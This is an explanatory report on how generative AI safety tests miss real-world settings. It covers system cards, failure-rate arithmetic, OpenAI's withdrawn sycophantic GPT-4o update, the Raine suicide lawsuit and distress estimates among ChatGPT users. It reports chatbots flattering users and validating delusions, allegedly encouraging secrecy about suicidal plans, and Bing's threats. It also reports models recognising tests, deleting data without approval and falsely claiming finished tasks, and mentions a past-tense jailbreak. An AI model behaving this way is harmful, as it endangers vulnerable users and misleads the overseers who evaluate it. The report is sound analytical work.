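# Generative AI in settings its safety tests did not cover, and how far the resulting harms are tracked

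## How models are tested, and how they reach settings outside the tests

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind on request. One model can draft a letter, summarise a medical consultation, write software or keep up a conversation for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

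A model's developer is the organisation that trains and releases it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer, such as a hospital, toy maker or police force, uses the model in a product or service. Before release, developers run pre-deployment evaluations, which test the model on a limited set of tasks, users and conditions. After release, people use the model in whatever settings they choose. "Setting" here covers who uses the model, for what purpose, in which language, for how long, with which connected tools and within which procedures. A model can perform differently in those settings than it did in the tests, a difference that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

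### What a system card reports

When developers release a model, they publish the results of their safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations and has looser restrictions on work in biology and computer security.

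Much of the card concerns dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. Other tests measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws and how much it speeds up AI research.

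Anthropic also tests how the model responds to harmful requests. It sends the model single prompts and counts the share of responses that do not help with the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Korean. Anthropic sends a matching set of sensitive but legitimate prompts to measure how often the model refuses without good reason. For longer exchanges, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

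The bias tests include 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides and a standard set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. One of these questions describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful, though the text does not say. To test reliability, Anthropic checks whether the model answers factual questions correctly, whether it falsely claims to have finished a task, and whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

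The card's most useful numbers on how much a setting matters come from a comparison that Anthropic makes almost in passing. It runs many of the harmful-request tests in two configurations. In one, the tester adds no further instructions and reaches the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests and receive answers. In the other, the tester uses claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, where a system prompt (a standing text that precedes every conversation) sets out how the model should behave.

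| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Conversations on elections: appropriate throughout | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

On single requests, the failure rate is 5.33% in one column and 0.47% in the other. The trained model is the same in both, so a page or so of instructions made an elevenfold difference, which is large. These results call for some caution because Anthropic grades strictly and ran the tests without the additional filters it applies in production. For example, a response that discourages drug use but explains how to make an injection safer can count as a failure. The margin on the 60% is also wide, and the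 system prompt made no visible difference to the election conversations.

Most deployers' products match neither column. A company that builds a tutoring service on the API, for example, will usually write its own system prompt. Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards in the system prompt, and to apply protections comparable to those of claude.ai wherever users may be in distress, but the results in the card cannot show who follows this advice. Anthropic also restricts claude.ai, the configuration with the better scores, to adults, while business customers may serve minors if they adopt further safeguards.

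*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's outputs from its outcomes, meaning its effects on people and institutions over time. It argues that model evaluations do not measure the facts that decide those outcomes (who uses the system, for what purpose, and under what oversight). *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported on a wide review by Google DeepMind researchers, in which 85.6% of safety evaluations tested a system's capability in isolation, 9.1% looked at people interacting with it, and 5.3% looked at its effects on society. Developers have since gone some way towards testing how models interact with users, as the simulated conversations show, although the simulated user is a program following a specification.

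### From the developer to the user

A model reaches users most directly through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai. The developer writes the app's system prompt, sets its age limit and chooses its filters, so conditions there are closest to those of the tests. Even there, access can be introduced in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

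A deployer uses the API to build the model into a product under its own name. The deployer decides who the users are, what instructions the model receives and what happens to the answers. It may sell the product to another company, which adapts it again, so a clinician may be three contracts away from the organisation that ran the safety tests. Large cloud companies also resell access to models on their platforms, alongside the storage and computing power that banks and hospitals already buy from them. Governments buy access too, directly or through contractors, on negotiated terms and sometimes for use on closed networks.

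With all these routes, the developer can set a usage policy that says what customers may do with the model, and can in principle cut off a customer who breaks it. By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that people can run it outside any monitored environment. Even where the developer keeps control of the model, the routes differ in how much of its use the developer can see.

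Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors. A fault in one model can appear in every product built on it, and because these products span so many sectors, developers and regulators have difficulty even knowing all the uses. Weidinger and Isaac proposed that model developers examine capabilities, application developers and public authorities examine how a product works for different groups of users, and wider society examine the broad effects. This division is sensible, but it fails when a deployer assumes that the developer's tests already covered its product.

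### How a setting can differ from the tests

A model's users may differ from the people its tests were designed around. Test prompts come from policy experts, contractors and other models, and what works for the expected users can fail for others. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

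The seven-language test is broad by the standards of the field, but it omits Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili and several thousand other languages. An evaluation across 83 languages, also in the review by Bengio and colleagues, found that models performed substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or little digital text. Safeguards can also fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data.

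Long conversations are harder for models to handle safely than short ones. On single messages about suicide and self-harm sent through the bare API, Anthropic measured 99.30% harmless responses, compared with the 60% for whole conversations in the table above. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a conversation gives the model many chances to fail and the simulated user keeps pushing. But Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and saw the model sometimes loosen limits it had already set, which they listed as a weakness still needing work.

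A model's behavior can also depend on which instructions a deployer adds or leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces, where the model handles email, browsing and sales software and can cause harm by sending, buying or deleting something without permission. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy on when the model must stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but made little difference for GPT-6 Astra (3.4% against 3.0%). The effect of a missing instruction therefore depends on the model, and a deployer has no obvious way to know it in advance.

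That test also shows what changes when a model has tools. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen for someone to read, but a model with access to a payment system can act on its mistake, and Bengio and colleagues stress that people then have fewer chances to step in. The tools and data sources also add their own faults. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that working systems often combine several models with data collection, other software and human decisions, so a benchmark score for one model gives a limited view of the whole. They add that settings change as users adapt their behaviour to the system and new uses appear after release.

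Finally, the harm depends on what people do with the output. Bengio and colleagues give the example of legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents because of hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements as fact. If the same invention appears in a rough draft that a lawyer checks, it takes only a few minutes to fix. A factuality test scores both cases the same. Whether anyone checks depends on the office, and fluent, confident text makes checking less likely.

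### The arithmetic of a setting nobody tested

All of this can be put in one line of algebra. Divide the uses of a model into settings, numbered by *i*. Let $r_i$ be the failure rate in setting *i*, $q_i$ the share of the test that comes from that setting, and $p_i$ its share of real use. The test then estimates

$$\sum_i q_i \times r_i$$

while real use yields

$$\sum_i p_i \times r_i$$

The two are equal if the test has the same mix of settings as real use. A setting with $q_i = 0$ contributes nothing to the estimate, no matter how high its failure rate is.

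Suppose a developer tests a chatbot only on short conversations, four fifths of them in English (an invented figure).

| Setting (invented figures) | Share of test, q | Share of use, p | Failure rate, r | q × r | p × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations in English | 80% | 55% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.055% |
| Short conversations in other languages | 20% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.125% |
| Very long conversations | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0 | 0.30% |
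| Deployers' products with connected tools | 0% | 5% | 4% | 0 | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.18% | 0.68% |

The test result implies 1,800 failures in a million conversations, but 6,800 occur. The two untested settings make up a fifth of the use and produce 5,000 of the failures. If the developer halves the failure rate in both tested settings in the next version, the test result also halves, from 0.18% to 0.09%, but the real rate falls by only about an eighth, from 0.68% to 0.59%. A developer who judged progress by the test would greatly overestimate it, even if it was being honest.

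Tests can also overstate how often models fail in real use, because developers often fill them with difficult cases on purpose, which makes $q_i$ large where $r_i$ is high. OpenAI warns that its benchmarks consist of cases where earlier models did badly, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. For the same reason, a good score cannot be converted into a number of people harmed unless somebody also measures the mix of real use.

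One remedy is to take the test cases from real use. OpenAI collected 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra generate a new one, while another model simulated the replies of the connected tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval. This method brings $q_i$ in the formula close to $p_i$, but only for OpenAI staff doing coding work. OpenAI does not treat the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because outside use involves a different mix of tasks.

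The formula also assumes that $r_i$ is the same in the test as in use, which may not hold because models increasingly recognise tests. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's advantage over its predecessor remained when OpenAI removed the cases with such signs. This supports the comparison between the two models, but doesn't show how far the absolute rates hold outside the simulation.

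Sample size also limits what a test can show, even if its mix of cases is perfect. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3 in *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If 800 million users each had one conversation of the tested kind, a rate within that limit could still mean failures for up to about 240,000 people. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

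In the simulation of Codex, for example, the monitor assigned no case across 54,218 tasks to its highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions in a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor misses nothing, the rule puts the limit on the rate of such actions at about 1 in 18,000 tasks. Similarly, OpenAI says that a zero rate of attacks in another of its tests "does not establish" that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

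Independence between tests is also a strong assumption. Anthropic built its new test of influence operations from sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations for each. If all 160 conversations went well and were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be just under 2%. If the ten conversations within a scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only sixteen tests, and the limit would be 17%. The actual limit is presumably between these two figures.

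### How strong the evidence for an evaluation gap is

Bengio and colleagues argue that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, because the tests have several weaknesses. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, or the questions may have been in its training data. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers got around the safety training of some models by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, a change so small that testers would be unlikely to think of testing it.

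The review cites two studies as evidence that models can score well on tests and still behave badly in use. In one, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. The experiment shows that a change any company might make for commercial reasons can do serious damage that standard tests miss, but it does not show how often this happens in products.

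In the other study, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many responses were unsafe, and many ambiguous ones would harm nobody. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between benchmark results and safety in actual use, but weak evidence of its size.

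Their review covers only evidence from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even by then, they report, hallucinations and many other failures had become less common. Better models lower many of the $r_i$, perhaps most of them. But the rates still differ across settings, as the two columns of Anthropic's table from September 2026 show, and those differences make a test misleading. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a model to find its faults, helps to discover settings with high rates. But the result depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make, and Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risk does not prove the risk is low. To learn how risky a system is in practice, they write, researchers have to study it in actual use, looking at how various people use it and how they fare afterwards.

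## Chatbots as confidants: Replika and the GPT-4o updates

OpenAI's staff had an early look at how people confide in a language model through the companion app Replika. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Replika was using OpenAI's model through the API to let customers create a chatbot friend. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed what followed for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common.

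Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Signs of dependence emerged when it started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, one of the researchers, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

Nobody had trained the model to provide therapy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her test did not measure how often Replika's users received such answers.

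OpenAI employees then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the technology at all. Krueger and others thought it risky, while their opponents held that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule dealt with erotica, but a companion app without any could still attract people who relied on it to get through a depression. Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

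OpenAI supplied Replika and could end the arrangement. Once people began to use ChatGPT in the same way, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and any restriction would apply to its own main product.

### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, the last on 25 April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because of its sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

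To make an update, OpenAI trains a pre-trained model further on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

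OpenAI has not disclosed the weights it used, but a version with two signals shows how the balance can tip. Let *a* be a response's score on the primary signal, *b* its score on user approval, and *w* the weight given to approval. The total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, while a flattering one scores *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 (invented figures). The candid answer then has a combined score of 0.8 − 0.4*w*, and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so training favours the candid answer as long as *w* is below 2/7, or about 29%. If *w* starts at zero and two separate changes each add 15 percentage points, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher after both, when *w* is 30%.

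This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have caused the problem. It also shows why testing changes one at a time, as OpenAI often does, gives limited reassurance about the finished model.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

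| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also questions on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly "off" |
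| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Did not exist in the release process | None |

A method for filling the gap in the last row already existed, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them not to be sycophantic, and the company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI admits that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". Its safety evaluations were a poor substitute because most of them were designed around a user who wanted to do harm rather than a lonely user who trusted the model too much.

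The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up data, after training it partly on the same kind of data. A model trained to please users will do well on a measure of how pleased they are, so the good result added little independent evidence.

The remaining check came from people who had talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers raised this. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Either way, OpenAI knew of the doubts when it weighed the testers' subjective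 impressions against good evaluations and satisfied users and released the update.

### The withdrawal, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." At least some of these users were baiting the model, so the examples don't show how often it answered like this.

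Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI caught the fault within a weekend, presumably because so many people posted that the flattery was ridiculous. Users who believed the praise had no reason to complain and would have appeared satisfied in the company's metrics. OpenAI had received a less public warning in March, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched for fraud,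 foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

The restored version, a late March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Altman conceded on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was among them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to revert to an even earlier version because it would lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore probably reduced the sycophancy for hundreds of millions of users but did not remove it.

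OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over hallucination, deception or personality problems, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

Relying more on testers has its own difficulties. The statistics blogger Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubted that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about an update's risks. The testers were right in April 2025, but OpenAI has not said how often they had misgivings about updates that turned out fine. Jessica also asked whether developers would have to check the entire model for new faults each time they added a new kind of feedback. The arithmetic above suggests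 that to some extent they would.

OpenAI wrote that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was something it "didn't see as much even a year ago" and had not been a primary focus. Such use may have been less common then, but Krueger had tested for the danger about five years before OpenAI's statement, and by the autumn of 2024 the company was running its own research on attachment to ChatGPT.

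### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Some failures take much longer to develop than flattery, which shows up in a single reply. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

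The way chatbots produce text is probably part of the explanation. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of intimate or despairing messages, that history makes up most of the input, and the model tends to continue in the same tone. Safety training that consists mostly of short exchanges would give the model little training in avoiding this. ChatGPT's memory feature also carries details from one conversation to the next, which can prolong the effect over weeks. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

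In 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In extended conversations, Bing's chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

Even without any weakening, the extra chances to fail in a long conversation add up. Let $h_t$ be the chance that reply number *t* is unsafe, given that all the earlier replies were safe. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with *n* replies is

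$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

A test made of single prompts estimates only $h_1$, the probability that the first reply is unsafe. Suppose that this is 0.1%, so the model scores 99.9%. If the probability stays constant, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing an unsafe one. If it instead rises by 0.01 percentage points with each reply, the chance is 89%. The test score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a model's safeguards weaken over a conversation.

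Some warning signs also appear only across several messages. OpenAI has since pointed out that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several conversations, suggests something more serious. A test that consists of one exchange cannot check whether the model notices such a pattern.

### What OpenAI and MIT found about heavy users

OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being grew out of the advanced voice mode it presented in May 2024. The voice sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and when the testing ended some told it, "I'll miss you." A group of OpenAI's safety researchers then worked on the study with specialists in human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

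That autumn the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, and separately recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. The chatbot's voice made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names for the chatbot or discussions of whether it was conscious.

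These results do not establish that heavy use caused the poor outcomes. People who are already lonely or unwell may turn to a chatbot more often, and heavy use may well affect their condition in turn. The month-long study was also too small to catch rare crises. If a chatbot triggered a breakdown in 1 of every 10,000 users, a study of 981 people would have about a 91% chance of seeing none.

Even as a correlation, the finding casts doubt on how OpenAI judged its updates. The company treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success, and HH did well on it the following April. If the people who use ChatGPT most are on average doing worst, a rise in daily use may come partly from users in trouble. OpenAI's spokesperson described the aim as "healthy engagement" and said the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful, but a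 count of returning users does not separate those who find it useful from those who are in trouble.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. That update therefore played no part in his death. In his last days he was presumably using the version that OpenAI restored at the end of April, and before that he had used older versions of GPT-4o.

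His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) sets out their complaint. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his mental health. The parents allege that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

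Adam's parents did not know about the conversations. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that they had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. About a week after Adam's death, they got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found the chats.

OpenAI's software had much more information. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had stored his age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the platform. Yet the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, received a self-harm risk score of 0%. If these figures are right, the system assessed each item separately and did not alert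 anyone who could act on the pattern.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This count does not separate harmful replies from any replies that mentioned suicide while urging him to call a crisis line.

The parents also argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a later model. The inference is plausible given what OpenAI has acknowledged about long interactions, but internal records would be better evidence.

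In October 2025 the plaintiffs amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, traces changes in OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. Until 2024 the rules called for a refusal when a user raised self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage self-harm, and in February 2025 it told the model to "take care in risky situations". The rules are public, but the claim that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement is the plaintiffs' interpretation. Continuing the conversation can be reasonable, since a flat refusal turns away a person who may have told nobody else. But this makes the safety of the whole conversation depend on how the model behaves many messages later.

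OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI also says that the plaintiffs quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

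The hundred referrals do not rule out the failure that OpenAI itself had described in August, in which a model responds correctly at first but harmfully much later. It is harder to determine whether the harmful replies caused the death, especially because Adam had had suicidal thoughts earlier. Those thoughts also made him the kind of user the safeguards were meant to protect.

The case is still pending. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with eleven other suits and paused all of them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the suits, and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over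 Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

State governments have also filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

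### GPT-5, and whether the changes helped

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. On the day the Raines sued, the company said the new model had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance, according to Fortune (2025). An update in October was meant to help the model recognise distress and calm conversations down. OpenAI also added break reminders and alerts for parents, and began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm.

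According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. That is a large improvement, but about half to three fifths of the problematic answers remained. OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The company was now at least testing the kind of conversation in which it knew its safeguards could fail, though up to one in twenty of these cases still went wrong.

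Outside researchers broadly agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition rather than a generic recommendation to call a hotline. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" in that area. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier research found that GPT-5 was significantly better in simulated crises but did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. All of these tests examined what the model writes and did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

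Some users disliked the safer model and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. It also planned to lift the ban from the Replika period and allow erotic conversations for adults. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI had changed the model and its safeguards, but it had as strong a commercial reason as before to make ChatGPT more engaging.

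Complaints about later conversations have followed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after the release of GPT-5. His family's suit, one of the 33 in San Francisco, alleges that he told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts in late March, and that the chatbot romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Like the Raines' claims, these are allegations, but they concern a period after OpenAI had made its main fixes.

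On 14 May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further work on risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% improvement in suicide and self-harm cases for the newer GPT-5.5 Instant. Without the failure rate before the change, readers cannot tell from that percentage how many of the test conversations still went wrong.

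## How OpenAI began to count users in distress

In early 2025 OpenAI was not measuring how many ChatGPT users were in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators were instead searching for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation material.

The study with MIT, which went online in March 2025, had given OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

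Altman later wrote on X that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, a team under Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, tried to estimate that percentage.

### How OpenAI produced its estimates

Heidecke's team analysed a statistical sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to classify them. The guides describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad responses look like. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged the conversations that seemed to fit them.

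The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as an isolated delusion. The guide to emotional reliance is meant to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Depression has no category of its own because OpenAI reasoned that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. A deeply depressed user who never mentions suicide may therefore not appear in any of the figures.

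OpenAI presented the results on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly what ChatGPT had at the time.

| What the conversations suggest | Share of weekly users | People in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
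| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show signs of more than one kind, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The total lies between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they do not overlap.

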